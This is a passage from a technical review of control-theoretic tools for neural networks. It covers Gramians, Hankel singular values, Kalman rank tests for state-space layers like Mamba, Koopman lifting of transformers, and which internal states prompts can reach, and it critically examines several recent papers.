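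| Layer 2, first | 0.464 | 0.689 | 0.075 | 0.689 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.073 | −0.438 | 0.002 | −0.438 |

The neuron with the highest score is completely unobservable according to Moon's observability Gramian. The zeros in C are correct only if the second layer stays fixed while the first changes, which doesn't happen in a forward pass. The output depends on both first-layer neurons, and more strongly on the second, even though its score is about a tenth of the first's.

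Treating each layer as a separate state, with the full derivatives as its sensor matrix, avoids this problem. Multiplying response by derivative gives contributions of 0.200 and 0.088 in the first layer, and 0.320 and −0.032 in the second. Both pairs add up to 0.288 because each sum is the same input–output Jacobian, so at a single input the Hankel singular values cannot show which layer matters more.

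In the dispute over brain controllability, Suweis and colleagues argue that a controllability measure is useful only if its effect can be separated from those of simpler measures. Moon's singular values do not meet this standard, but the separate measures of how strongly each neuron is driven and read contain more information than the input–output Jacobian.

All these figures depend on the input. Moon's second network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and two outputs. Moon reports that its largest Hankel singular value falls from 0.198 to 0.060 when the input moves from (0.3, −0.2) to (−2, −2), where the activation functions are flatter. The published weights give about 0.033 at the second input, so the drop is larger than reported.

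### Activation covariance and logit Jacobians

Hidden layers have distinct values if the Gramians are averages over many inputs. Hamadouche and Hussain take this approach with fully connected networks that classify images. They train one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each hidden layer they compute

G_c = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

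G_o = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

where h is the layer's activation vector, μ is its mean over the images, and J(x) is the Jacobian of the ten logits with respect to h for image x. The activation covariance G_c takes the place of the controllability Gramian, and G_o takes the place of the observability Gramian. A third, balanced test uses G_c^½ G_o G_c^½, which has the same eigenvalues as G_c G_o.

For each matrix, the "rank" is the number of eigenvalues, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 99.99% of the sum of all the eigenvalues. This rank depends on the sizes of the eigenvalues, so a direction with a small but nonzero eigenvalue may not count.

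| Count | MNIST, by layer | MNIST, total | CIFAR-10, by layer | CIFAR-10, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 256 / 256 / 256 / 256 | 1,024 | 2048 / 1024 / 1024 / 512 | 4,608 |
| Covariance rank | 251 / 249 / 250 / 248 | 998 | 2035 / 769 / 1012 / 503 | 4,319 |
| Logit rank | 218 / 218 / 215 / 10 | 661 | 765 / 923 / 501 / 10 | 2,199 |
| Balanced rank | 114 / 90 / 63 / 10 | 277 | 410 / 521 / 398 / 10 | 1,339 |

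Hamadouche and Hussain call the totals "state order". But if depth is the time variable, the state is one layer's activation vector, so the MNIST network has a state of 256 numbers at each of four steps rather than a single state of 1,024 numbers.

The images excite almost every direction in the MNIST network, but far fewer directions matter once the effect on the logits is included. The count of 10 in the last layer reflects the architecture rather than training, because ten logits that depend linearly on 256 neurons can respond to at most ten independent directions.

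The same limit applies to the Jacobian for any single image at the earlier layers. The rank across all the images can reach 218 there only because different images have different Jacobians. A direction counts as observable if it affects the logits for enough of the images, even if it has no effect for others. A rank of 218 therefore does not mean that someone could recover 218 coordinates of the state from the ten logits for one image.

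Interpreting a covariance as a controllability Gramian requires assumptions about the inputs. Kao and Hennequin explain that the controllability Gramian of a linear system is the covariance of the activity that results from stimulating each input channel individually. *Noise Response Data Reveal Novel Controllability Gramian for Nonlinear Network Dynamics* (2016) proposes a Gramian for nonlinear systems and shows that it equals the covariance of their uncontrolled activity under environmental noise.

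Pixels in images are correlated, so the covariance of a layer's activations generally differs from the controllability Gramian. To first order, the covariance is BΣBᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the pixels, while the Gramian for independently adjustable pixels is BBᵀ. If two pixels always have the same value in the data, researchers cannot tell from the activations what changing only one of them would do. Low variance in a direction therefore shows only that the data seldom move the state that way. A new kind of image might, and a researcher who can add vectors to the activations can move the state in that direction immediately.

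Multiplying the two averages can also give a misleading result. Suppose a coordinate is 1 or −1, equally often, for half of the images, and a later layer removes its effect on the logit for those images. For the other half, the coordinate is always 0, and the logit's slope with respect to it is 1. The coordinate's variance and average squared slope are both 0.5, so the balanced value is 0.25, although the coordinate's variation never affects the logit. Averaging |J(x)(h − μ)|² over the images gives zero instead. This is only a first-order estimate, though, and J(x) may not be accurate for a deviation as large as h − μ.

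### What the smaller networks show

Hamadouche and Hussain use the balanced ranks in two ways. They keep the original MNIST network but project its activations onto the 277 selected directions, which removes everything outside those directions except the mean. They also build a new network with layers of 114, 90, 63 and 10 neurons and train it from scratch. They do the same for CIFAR-10. For comparison, they remove neurons from the original networks until the layers have the same widths as those in the new networks.

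| Network | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.60% | 54.45% |
| Original with projected activations | 96.00% | 53.71% |
| Original with neurons removed | 34.50% | 11.40% |
| Original with neurons removed, then more training | 91.75% | 55.22% |
| New network with the reduced widths | 95.45% | 54.44% |
| Linear classifier without hidden layers | 90.70% | 38.71% |

The new networks are the paper's main result. The MNIST network has 73% fewer parameters than the original, and the CIFAR-10 network has 83% fewer and runs about three times as fast. This shows that networks of these sizes can learn the tasks about as well as the originals. But each new network reuses only four layer widths from the original, not its weights or activations, so its accuracy doesn't show that the directions discarded from the original were unimportant.

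It also doesn't show that the Gramians are a good way to choose widths, because Hamadouche and Hussain don't compare the chosen widths with others of similar total size. For MNIST, four layers of 97 neurons would have 105,643 parameters, compared with 106,323 for the network they trained. If such a network did equally well, the Gramians would have contributed little beyond showing that the original was too large. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that many smaller networks might do well. The new network has a lower cross-entropy loss than the original (1.52 compared with 1.74), which may mean that the original overfitted its training data. Hamadouche and Hussain also cite earlier work in which pruned architectures trained from scratch could match or outperform ones that kept their inherited weights.

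The projected networks are better evidence about the original activations, because their weights did not change. Restricting the state to 27% of its directions on MNIST and 29% on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing neurons to reach the same widths, without further training, lowered it by 62 points on MNIST and 43 on CIFAR-10. Part of this gap comes from projection itself rather than the Gramians, since a projection can use any combination of neurons and keeps the mean activation, while pruning must keep or discard whole neurons. A fairer comparison would project onto the same number of highest-variance or random directions.

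Accuracy is also a lenient measure of how well the projection preserves the output. On MNIST, the cross-entropy loss rose from 0.199 to 0.254 although accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The classical error bound for balanced truncation doesn't apply to these nonlinear networks, and Hamadouche and Hussain say they have no general bound to replace it. They warn that the selected ranks may miss directions that become important when the data change.

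### Directions that vary and directions that matter

The most useful part of this work for interpretability is distinguishing directions that the data drive from directions that the output reads. The table gives three made-up directions in a layer and their effects on one logit.

| Direction | Typical variation in the data | Change in the logit per unit | Typical effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
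| a | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In ordinary use, direction c contributes most to the variation in the logit. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, would instead rank direction a first, and a method based only on gradients would rank direction b first.

A direction can be strongly driven but weakly read. Kao and Hennequin describe recordings from two visual areas of the macaque brain, V1 and V2, in which a small set of V1 directions predicted the activity in V2. Other V1 directions had little influence on V2 but accounted for a considerable part of the variation in V1. The all-ones direction in transformers with LayerNorm is an extreme case.

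Brain–computer interfaces provide an example closer to b. In experiments that Kao and Hennequin review, monkeys used the recorded activity of neurons in their motor cortex to move a cursor. They struggled to learn when the experimenters linked the cursor to patterns of activity that the neurons rarely produced. The cursor would have responded to those patterns, but the monkeys could not easily generate them.

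A steering vector can push a language model's activations along such a direction. In the table, adding one unit along b changes the logit by 5, ten times b's typical effect in the data. A large steering effect is therefore good evidence that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that the model relies on it when processing ordinary text. A direction that has little effect on one set of prompts may also have a large effect on another set that drives it more strongly.

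Neither Moon nor Hamadouche and Hussain test a transformer, though both papers suggest it as future work. For the residual stream at one position, the covariance requires only forward passes. The logit Jacobian looks more expensive, because it has a row for every token in a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000. In many models, however, the logits equal Uz, where U is the unembedding matrix and z is the normalised final vector. If K is the Jacobian of z with respect to the residual vector at some layer, then

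JᵀJ = KᵀUᵀUK

The matrix UᵀU is the same for every prompt, and K has only d rows. Computing K for Qwen3-8B-Base therefore takes 4,096 backward passes per prompt, which is feasible for a sample of prompts but too slow for every generated token.

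## Networks for which a linear model is available

Some networks contain a linear system by design, and Kalman's tests apply to that part without Jacobians. For other networks, researchers can look for functions of the state that evolve linearly even though the state itself does not.

### Kalman's test for a state-space layer

A state-space layer reads a text one token at a time and keeps what it needs in a state h, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. In S4, one of the first such layers in deep learning, each coordinate of the layer's input (a channel) drives its own small linear system:

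h(k+1) = A h(k) + b x(k)

y(k) = c h(k)

Here time is token position, x(k) is the channel's value at token k, and after training A, b and c are the same at every token. If the system is stable, old information fades as new inputs arrive, unlike in a transformer's key–value cache.

Many layers use a diagonal A, with the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_n on the diagonal. This costs little generality because, as Chahine and colleagues note, a small perturbation makes any matrix diagonalisable over the complex numbers. The i-th entry of A^j b is then λ_i^j b_i, so Kalman's matrix factors:

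[b, Ab, …, A^(n−1)b] = diag(b_1, …, b_n) V

The i-th row of V is (1, λ_i, λ_i², …, λ_i^(n−1)). This is a Vandermonde matrix, and its determinant is the product of the differences λ_j − λ_i over all pairs i < j. The determinant of Kalman's matrix is therefore

b_1 b_2 ⋯ b_n × Π (λ_j − λ_i)

The layer is controllable exactly when all eigenvalues are distinct and no entry of b is zero. If b_i were zero, the input would never reach coordinate i. If λ_1 and λ_2 were equal, the combination b_2 h_1 − b_1 h_2 would be multiplied by λ_1 at every step, regardless of the input. The earlier example, with A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and b = (1, 0.01), meets both conditions, and the determinant of its controllability matrix is 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.004.

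A layer can pass this test and still be almost impossible to steer. For example, if a layer has 16 real eigenvalues evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95 and every entry of b is one, the determinant of Kalman's matrix is about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰. If the 16 eigenvalues are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.99 in the complex plane, the determinant is about 1.3 billion in absolute value. All singular values of the matrix then lie between 3.4 and 4, so inputs over 16 steps can drive the state about equally well in every direction. Both layers have distinct eigenvalues, but those on the circle are much further apart.

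The linear recurrent unit (LRU) also has fixed matrices, and it feeds all channels into one shared state. With several inputs, an eigenvalue of A can repeat without loss of controllability, as long as the rows of B for that eigenvalue are linearly independent. One LRU that Chahine and colleagues train has 512 input channels and 384 state coordinates. For almost any A and B of that size, two steps are enough to reach every state, so passing the test gives little information about A.

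### Observability conditions and aliasing

By duality, a diagonal layer with one output is observable exactly when the eigenvalues are distinct and no entry of c is zero. Gracyk (2025), in *Observability conditions for neural state-space models with eigenvalues*, proves a version for layers with several outputs. If A = VΛV⁻¹, with Λ diagonal and V now the matrix of eigenvectors, the layer is observable if the eigenvalues are distinct and the first row of CV has no zeros, because the first output alone then determines the state. Gracyk applies this to Mamba, a later state-space architecture, but writes its matrices as constants, so the theorem covers layers with fixed matrices.

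Gracyk turns the condition into a training penalty that is zero once every gap between eigenvalues and every relevant entry of CV exceeds a positive constant. The constant is chosen to allow for rounding errors. In a test with three state coordinates, Gracyk confirmed directly that the observability matrix had full rank. This was already hard to check with 15 coordinates.

A related condition, that C sends no eigenvector of A to zero, is necessary and sufficient for observability, provided every eigenvector is checked. The paper calls it necessary but not sufficient, and gives as a counterexample the 3 × 3 identity matrix with sensor rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). But every nonzero vector is an eigenvector of the identity, and C sends (1, 1, −1) to zero, so the example does not meet the condition. When the eigenvalues are distinct, checking one set of three eigenvectors is enough.

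Layers that convert a continuous-time A to steps of length Δ can lose observability in the conversion. Gracyk states the classical condition that, for the exponential conversion e^(ΔA), no two eigenvalues of A may have imaginary parts that differ by a nonzero multiple of 2π/Δ. Eigenvalues that differ only by such a multiple become equal after conversion, as happened with the oscillating particle sampled at multiples of half its period. Layers with only real eigenvalues don't have this problem.

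### What lies outside the recurrence

These tests are exact for a layer with fixed matrices, but they assume that x(k) can be chosen freely. In a network, x(k) is computed from tokens through embeddings, earlier layers and usually a normalisation step, so it is bounded and takes only certain values.

Channels that pass the test individually can still fail it together. For example, two channels with the same eigenvalue that always receive the same signal are each controllable, but no input can set their states independently. After the recurrence, gates multiply the layer's output by factors computed from its input, and further nonlinear layers follow. So even if every layer passes the test, there may be no text that produces a chosen combination of states across the network, and the logits may not reveal those states.

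### Mamba's input-dependent matrices

In Mamba, the matrices depend on the token the layer is reading. Chahine and colleagues write one channel as

h(k+1) = exp(Δ(x_k) A) h(k) + Δ(x_k) B(x_k) x(k)

y(k) = C(x_k) h(k)

where x_k contains all the channels' values at token k. Once the text is given, the matrices are known, so the layer is a linear time-varying system with the finite-horizon Gramians described earlier. These Gramians show how the state would respond if x(k) changed and the matrices stayed the same. A real change of input changes the matrices too. Freezing them is similar to Golden's detached Jacobian, which reproduces the output for one input but not its response to changes.

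For example, suppose B(x) = x, so that h(k+1) = 0.5 h(k) + x(k)². At x = 2 the frozen system is 0.5 h + 2x, which passes Kalman's test. Its slope in x is 2, but the true slope is 4, so it underestimates the response to a small change in input by half. Negative inputs can also make the frozen system's state negative, while the true state can't become negative if it starts at zero.

The fixed-matrix test can also understate controllability. Hamdan, Pan and Cetin (2024), in *Sparse Mamba*, explain that Mamba-2 simplifies A to a single number times the identity. A constant B would then confine the input's effect to one line, but Mamba-2 computes a new B for each token. If one token gives (1, 0) and the next gives (0, 1), their contributions together span the plane. How much of the state space a text can reach therefore depends on which vectors B the tokens can produce, which the eigenvalues of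 A don't determine.

Hamdan and colleagues build variants of the original Mamba whose matrices have controllable or observable canonical form. With two state coordinates, the controllable form has an A with rows (0, 1) and (−a_1, −a_0) and b = (0, 1). Then Ab = (1, −a_0), so the matrix [b, Ab] has rank two for any coefficients. They report a 5% improvement in perplexity and 3% less training time. These gains are unlikely to come from controllability in Kalman's sense, because the original Mamba, by their description, already starts from a matrix with distinct eigenvalues (−1, −2, −3 and so on). The canonical form also changes how many parameters A has and how training adjusts them, and either change could explain the gains.

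### An influence score for trained Mamba models

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, measure how strongly each token affects the later outputs of a Mamba layer. Their Influence Score for token k is

Σ_j ‖C_j A_(j−1) ⋯ A_(k+1) B_k‖

where j runs from k to the end of the text, and the term for j = k is ‖C_k B_k‖. They average the scores over layers. The score is graded, like a Gramian, and combines how strongly a token drives the state with how strongly the outputs read it.

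A high score doesn't imply that a layer is controllable. Two identical state coordinates can both respond strongly even though they can't be set separately. The formula also treats the matrices as constants, so it leaves out a token's effect on them. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every entry before summing over the state coordinates, so it misses cancellation. With B = (1, 1) and C = (1, −1), the two contributions to the output cancel, but the algorithm assigns them a direct influence of 2.

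Mabrok and Zafari tested one model with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion, one of which was trained on a more carefully filtered dataset. On reasoning prompts, the mean score was 127 for the small model, 292 for the large model trained on the more carefully filtered dataset, and 214 for the other large model. They conclude that the score grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, but they tested only two model sizes, and the scores of the two large models differ by 36% even though the models are the same size.

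The last third of the layers scored 6 to 11 times as high as the first third. Each score describes a layer's recurrence in isolation, so this doesn't establish that late layers affect the logits more. Tokens late in the text scored 75–97% as high as early ones, although the abstract describes a strong recency bias. The definition favours early tokens, since they have more later outputs to influence. The abstract and the results are also inconsistent about whether content words score higher than function words in all three models or only in the one with filtered data.

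### Balanced truncation during training

Chahine and colleagues use Hankel singular values to shrink state-space layers during training. For a diagonal A with real eigenvalues, the entries of the controllability Gramian have a closed form, (BBᵀ)_ij / (1 − λ_i λ_j), and a similar formula gives the observability Gramian. On most tasks, they compute the singular values up to four times in the first tenth of training. Each time, they keep the fewest state coordinates whose singular values make up a chosen share of the total, such as 90%, and delete the rest by balanced truncation.

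This works only if directions that matter little early on don't become important later. Chahine and colleagues prove that the values change continuously with the weights, which limits how far one training step can move them. They cannot prove that the ranking stays the same, but in their experiments it mostly did after the first few thousand steps.

The table compares the shrunken LRUs with LRUs that had the smaller size from the start. Each accuracy is the average of the best three of five runs.

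| Task | Full state | Accuracy | Reduced state | Accuracy, shrunk in training | Accuracy, small from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 384 | 86.5% | 57 | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| Sequential MNIST | 256 | 97.3% | 13 | 95.9% | 92.6% |
| ListOps (nested list operations) | 256 | 49.7% | 82 | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| AAN (matching related papers) | 256 | 87.3% | 84 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 192 | 84.7% | 95 | 82.2% | 82.7% |
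| Pathfinder (tracing lines) | 256 | 98.3% | 35 | 96.6% | 97.3% |

The method helped on the first three tasks but not on the last three. Chahine and colleagues explain that it can help only where a larger state improves accuracy, that a larger state barely did so on AAN and Pathfinder, and that the IMDB models overfitted too early. On CIFAR-10, reducing the state to 93 coordinates gave 85.7% accuracy and made training 1.5 times as fast.

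A further experiment makes a comparison missing from Hamadouche and Hussain's work on image classifiers. The researchers cut the state from 256 to 32 coordinates on sequential MNIST, removing the directions with the smallest Hankel singular values, random directions or those with the largest values. Removing the smallest caused almost no loss. After random removal, the models ended only slightly better than models that had 32 coordinates from the start. After removal of the largest, the models did not recover during the remaining 90% of training. This is good evidence that Hankel singular values identify directions that matter to a trained network, at least for one small layer on one easy task.

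The classical error bound applies to each linear system separately, not to the whole network with its gates and nonlinear layers. Mamba poses a further difficulty because each input has its own matrices. Chahine and colleagues average the matrices over inputs and truncate the average system. They warn that this system may be unstable, uncontrollable or unobservable. For instance, if B is 1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, its average is zero, so the average system is uncontrollable even though the input drives the state in both cases.

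### Lifting a nonlinear system

A nonlinear system can become linear if we follow more quantities than its state coordinates. Consider

x_1(k+1) = 0.9 x_1(k)

x_2(k+1) = 0.5 x_2(k) + x_1(k)²

The x_1² term makes this system nonlinear. But x_1² is multiplied by 0.81 at each step, so the three quantities (x_1, x_2, x_1²) evolve exactly linearly, with a matrix whose rows are (0.9, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 1) and (0, 0, 0.81).

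The general tool is the Koopman operator. If F maps each state x to the next one, the operator turns any function ψ(x) into ψ(F(x)), its value one step later. It is linear in ψ even if F is nonlinear, because the next value of a sum of functions is the sum of their next values. But the space of all functions has infinitely many dimensions. A finite matrix requires a finite set of functions that is closed, meaning that the next value of each is a weighted sum of the current values of all of them. Such a set may not exist in a useful form. For x(k+1) = x(k)², a set of powers that includes x must also include x², x⁴, x⁸ and so on.

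With inputs, Dhor and Chen look for a controlled realisation, which is a pair of matrices A and B such that

Ψ(F(x, u)) = A Ψ(x) + B u

where Ψ(x) is the vector of chosen functions. This requires more than a closed set. If we add an input u to x_1 in the example, the next value of x_1² becomes

0.81 x_1² + 1.8 u x_1 + u²

For any fixed u, this is a weighted sum of x_1², x_1 and the constant function 1, so the functions 1, x_1, x_2 and x_1² form a closed set. Dhor and Chen prove that a closed set gives a matrix A_u for each input u. Here the matrix changes with the input because one of the weights is 1.8u. The additive form B u is an extra assumption, and where it fails they use the A and B with the smallest average squared error.

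### Fitting a lifted model to three transformers

Using Wikipedia text, Dhor and Chen record the residual vector at one token position and the attention writes, which serve as the input u. For the main measurements they use 32 functions, a mix of the directions of greatest variance in the activations and random Fourier features (bounded, wave-like functions of the activations). They keep only the 64 directions in which the attention writes vary most. They fit A and B by least squares separately for each layer, because this gave prediction errors 16–39% smaller than fitting one A to all layers.

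Their main theorem concerns the eigenvalues of A, which don't change if someone replaces the chosen functions with independent combinations of them. With M samples and N functions, the error in the estimated eigenvalues is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√((N + log(1/δ)) / M)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Four times as much data therefore halves the error. They also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on M. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the set of functions is closed and that the inputs are uncorrelated with those functions.

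Nobody knows the true eigenvalues for a trained transformer, so the researchers split the data in two, fitted a model to each half and compared the results. The table gives the measured rates and the checks on the assumptions.

| Measurement at a middle layer | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 2,304 | 4,096 |
| Exponent of M (predicted: −0.5) | −0.286 | −0.329 | −0.506 |
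| Prediction error over one layer, chosen functions | 0.301 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| Prediction error over one layer, random directions | 0.350 | 0.447 | 0.382 |
| Strongest correlation between functions and attention writes | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Share of the attention writes that the functions explain | 8% | 22% | 16% |

Only Qwen3-8B-Base reached the predicted rate, and only for the largest error among the eigenvalues. The exponent for its median error was −0.338. In GPT-2 small, quadrupling the data reduced the disagreement by a factor of about 1.5 instead of the predicted 2. The comparison also can't detect an error that both halves share, so the eigenvalues can be reproducible and still describe the network incorrectly.

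As an independent check, Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the residual vector's length to the functions. The largest eigenvalues in the three models were then 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291, close to the measured growth in length per layer of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326.

Other checks failed. The researchers tested whether the eigenvectors of A identify the directions GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something in a sentence, a task for which earlier work had mapped the relevant attention heads. Removing eight directions chosen using the eigenvectors reduced the model's preference for the right name by 25%, compared with 60% for eight directions of high variance. Removing random directions never reduced it by more than 7%. The set of important eigenvectors also changed considerably from one sample of data to another.

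A few high-variance directions predicted the residual vector at a later layer better than a few eigenvectors did. Their advantage shrank by a factor of four as the gap between the layers grew from one to nine, but the eigenvectors never did better.

Comparing models by their eigenvalues also failed. The method classified all 36 pairs from different model families as different, but it also found differences in all nine comparisons between copies of one model that differed only in their random starting weights. Dhor and Chen conclude that the eigenvalues are a reproducible fingerprint of a model rather than a readable description of how it works.

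### Effective rank and the truncation bound

In Qwen3-8B-Base, the attention writes had an effective rank of 10.8 out of 4,096. Dhor and Chen define effective rank as the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction, which differs from Everett's definition. The low value shows that ordinary text drives the residual stream very unevenly, but the writes could still span all 4,096 dimensions. For example, the effective rank would also be 10.8 if the strongest direction had a variance of 1 and each of the other 4,095 had a variance of 0.0024.

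Dhor and Chen use this to tighten the error bound for balanced truncation. The classical bound allows inputs of equal size in every direction. They replace B with B G_u^½, where G_u is the covariance of the attention writes, which weights each direction by its typical size. The bound keeps its form, but its Hankel singular values are smaller relative to the strongest input. Under further assumptions, they estimate that this would multiply the bound by √(10.8/4,096), making it about 20 times tighter. The bound improves little if the chosen functions respond mainly to the strongest direction of the attention writes.

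The bound also requires all eigenvalues of A to have absolute value below one, but the eigenvalues for the growing length don't meet this condition. Dhor and Chen suggest shrinking A first, which loosens the bound. The bound relies on infinite sums, which don't suit a run of 36 layers that each have a different A. Finally, the bound compares the lifted model with a smaller version of itself and doesn't include the gap between the lifted model and the transformer.

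### Whether the chosen functions form a closed set

The prediction errors in the table would be zero if the functions formed a closed set and the additive form held. For a single layer, the errors are 15% to 30% of the size of the values being predicted, and they can build up over several layers. A low error isn't sufficient evidence of a good model, because each layer changes the residual stream only slightly, which makes the next values easy to predict. Dhor and Chen also point out that nearly constant functions would give almost no error while carrying no information about the state.

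They also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into many rarely active parts. Selecting the features that were active most often gave errors two to three times those of their own functions, while selecting the features with the highest variance gave smaller errors than their own functions. How close a set of functions comes to being closed therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose it. They had specified in advance that the autoencoder features should do worst, and their own functions best, in at least 80% of cases, but this ordering held in only 49%.

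### Whether attention writes are external inputs

Attention writes depend partly on the state, through the position's own query, and the table shows how strongly. In Gemma-2-2B, one combination of the writes has a correlation of 0.96 with a combination of the 32 chosen functions of the state, so the functions account for 92% of its variance. Over all directions, they account for only 22% of the variance of the writes, but the writes may also depend on the state through other functions.

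These correlations violate the theorem's assumption that inputs and functions are uncorrelated. Least squares can still give a stable A, but it need not be the average of the matrices A_u in the theorem. As an alternative, Dhor and Chen subtract the part of the writes that the functions predict and use only the remainder as the input. This changed the eigenvalues by five to nine times the difference between the two halves of the data.

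A little algebra shows what the choice changes. Write the attention output as u = ΓΨ(x) + v, where ΓΨ(x) is the predictable part and v is the rest. Then

A Ψ(x) + B u = (A + BΓ) Ψ(x) + B v

The matrix A describes the effect of a change in the state when attention's contribution stays fixed, while A + BΓ also includes attention's response to that change. For example, if x(l+1) = x(l) + u(l), where attention contributes u(l) = −0.5 x(l) + v(l), the eigenvalue is 1 for A and 0.5 for A + BΓ. Someone who adds steering vectors needs A + BΓ, because attention in later layers will respond to the changed state.

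Kalman's test gives the same result for both descriptions. If wᵀB = 0, then wᵀ(A + BΓ) = wᵀA, so any direction that inputs cannot influence in one description, they cannot influence in the other. This is called the invariance of controllability under state feedback. Gramians and control energies do change. Passing the test would mean little here, however, because with 64 input directions and 32 functions, B alone will normally have rank 32, which makes the lifted model controllable in one step for any A.

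### From the lifted state back to the residual stream

Even an exact lifted model can mislead about the original state. If the model uses 32 functions of a residual vector in Qwen3-8B-Base, controlling all 32 function values would fix at most 32 of the vector's 4,096 dimensions. Random Fourier features are also bounded, but a linear model that passes Kalman's test predicts that inputs can make them arbitrarily large.

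A lifted system with more functions than state coordinates can't be controllable in Kalman's sense, even if the original system is. For example, the three quantities (x_1, x_2, x_1²) always lie on a surface, because the third is the square of the first, so no input can produce the values (1, 0, 5). In the earlier system with a cube, x_1(k+1) = u(k) and x_2(k+1) = x_2(k) + x_1(k)³, two successive inputs can take any state to any other, but (x_1, x_2, x_1³) always stays on a surface.

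A fitted model can also err in the other direction. In the version of that system with a square, x_2 can never decrease. Suppose someone collects data with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and includes x_1² among the functions. The next value of x_1² is u², and the best straight-line fit to u² on that range is u − 1/6. According to the fitted model, inputs can produce every pair (x_1, x_2), and an input of −5/6 lowers x_2 by 1 two steps later. In the actual system, this input raises x_2 by 0.69.

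Observability carries over from the lifted model to the network more easily than controllability does. If a lifted model is exact and observable, its outputs determine the values of all its functions. If those values determine the state, for example because the functions include every coordinate, then the outputs determine the state too. A set of 32 continuous functions can't determine a state of 4,096 numbers, but a larger set can come closer on ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, Dhor and Chen reconstructed the 768 coordinates of the residual vector from 128 functions with a typical error of 23%.

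## Which internal states prompts can reach

The rank tests for steering vectors rely on small changes to the input, so they don't apply to a chatbot's user, who can only choose discrete tokens. When prompts are the only input, the internal state is not controllable, whatever the model's weights are.

### Countable prompts

Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens, which allows roughly 10^44,300 prompts. Even without a length limit, prompts would be countable, because they could be numbered in order of length and then alphabetically. At any given layer, each prompt produces one residual vector at the last position, so the reachable vectors are countable too. Every ball in the 2,304-dimensional residual space contains uncountably many points, so the reachable vectors can't fill one. The residual stream is therefore not accessible, let alone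 controllable. Random sampling doesn't change this, because the tokens the model adds come from the same vocabulary.

A countable set of reachable states can still come arbitrarily close to every state. Suppose the state is a single real number and the inputs are two integers a and b, which produce the state a + b√2. Almost every real number is unreachable, including 0.5. But 6√2 − 8 is about 0.485, 35√2 − 49 is about 0.497, and larger integers can produce states arbitrarily close to 0.5 or any other real number.

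A language model has too few short prompts for their vectors to come close to every point in a region, but counting doesn't rule this out for longer prompts. Coming within 0.05 of every point in a unit cube, in each of 2,304 coordinates, takes at least 10^2,304 different vectors. Gemma-2-2B has fewer possible prompts than that at lengths up to 426 tokens, and more at 427 tokens. Whether the vectors for longer prompts spread out evenly enough to come this close depends on the weights. They can't spread over the whole space, because the final vector always stays within a limited distance of some token embedding.

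The discrete input, rather than the layers, limits which internal states prompts can reach. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that GPT-style transformers can produce any combination of final vectors if the starting vectors at all positions can be chosen freely. Each step maps x to x + f(x), where x contains the vectors at all positions and f is a sublayer with its normalisation, which keeps the length of f(x) at or below some number M. For a target y, the map from x to y − f(x) sends the ball of radius M around y into itself. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some x in the ball satisfies x = y − f(x), and the step takes that x to y. Repeating the argument from the last step back to the first gives starting vectors that produce the chosen final vectors.

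Jiang and Haghtalab point out that such an input may be hard to find even though it exists. Someone who controls only a prefix of free vectors has less power, because the last position still starts from an ordinary token embedding.

### Different prompts, different states

Prompts can reach few of a model's possible internal states, but different prompts almost never lead to the same one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability one over the random initial weights, different prompts give different final residual vectors at the last position.

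The theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and a finite context length. Each block needs at least one attention head, the width must be at least four, and the MLP's nonlinearity must be analytic. The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution. Training may take any finite number of gradient descent steps, on any batches of data, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

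For two prompts s and s′, the proof considers

h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

where r(s; θ) is the final vector for prompt s and weights θ. This function is analytic in θ, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts therefore shows that almost all choices do. If the prompts end in different tokens, one can set everything except the embeddings to zero, and the network passes the last embedding through unchanged. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can carry information about the first difference to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have measure zero.

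A gradient step has zero probability of moving the weights onto one of these exceptional sets. The step maps θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and L is the loss. The determinant of this map's Jacobian is also analytic and is not identically zero, so the step cannot map a set of positive volume to a set of zero volume. The weights therefore still have a density after the step.

This result is compatible with the earlier limits on observability. No continuous function can map every pair of real numbers to a different real number, but a + b√2 does so for pairs of integers. The theorem likewise separates only the states that prompts produce. It also guarantees no minimum distance between them, just as the pairs (0, 0) and (41, −29) give values as close as 0 and −0.012.

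Some practical models fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The proof uses a separate learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2, but Llama, Gemma and Qwen models encode position only in how queries and keys interact. In such a model, a prompt of one repeated token gives the same final vector for any number of repetitions, because attention averages identical values. A start token, which Llama and Gemma put before every text, prevents this. Large models are also usually trained with Adam, whose steps depend on earlier gradients, and the theorem does not include this optimiser.

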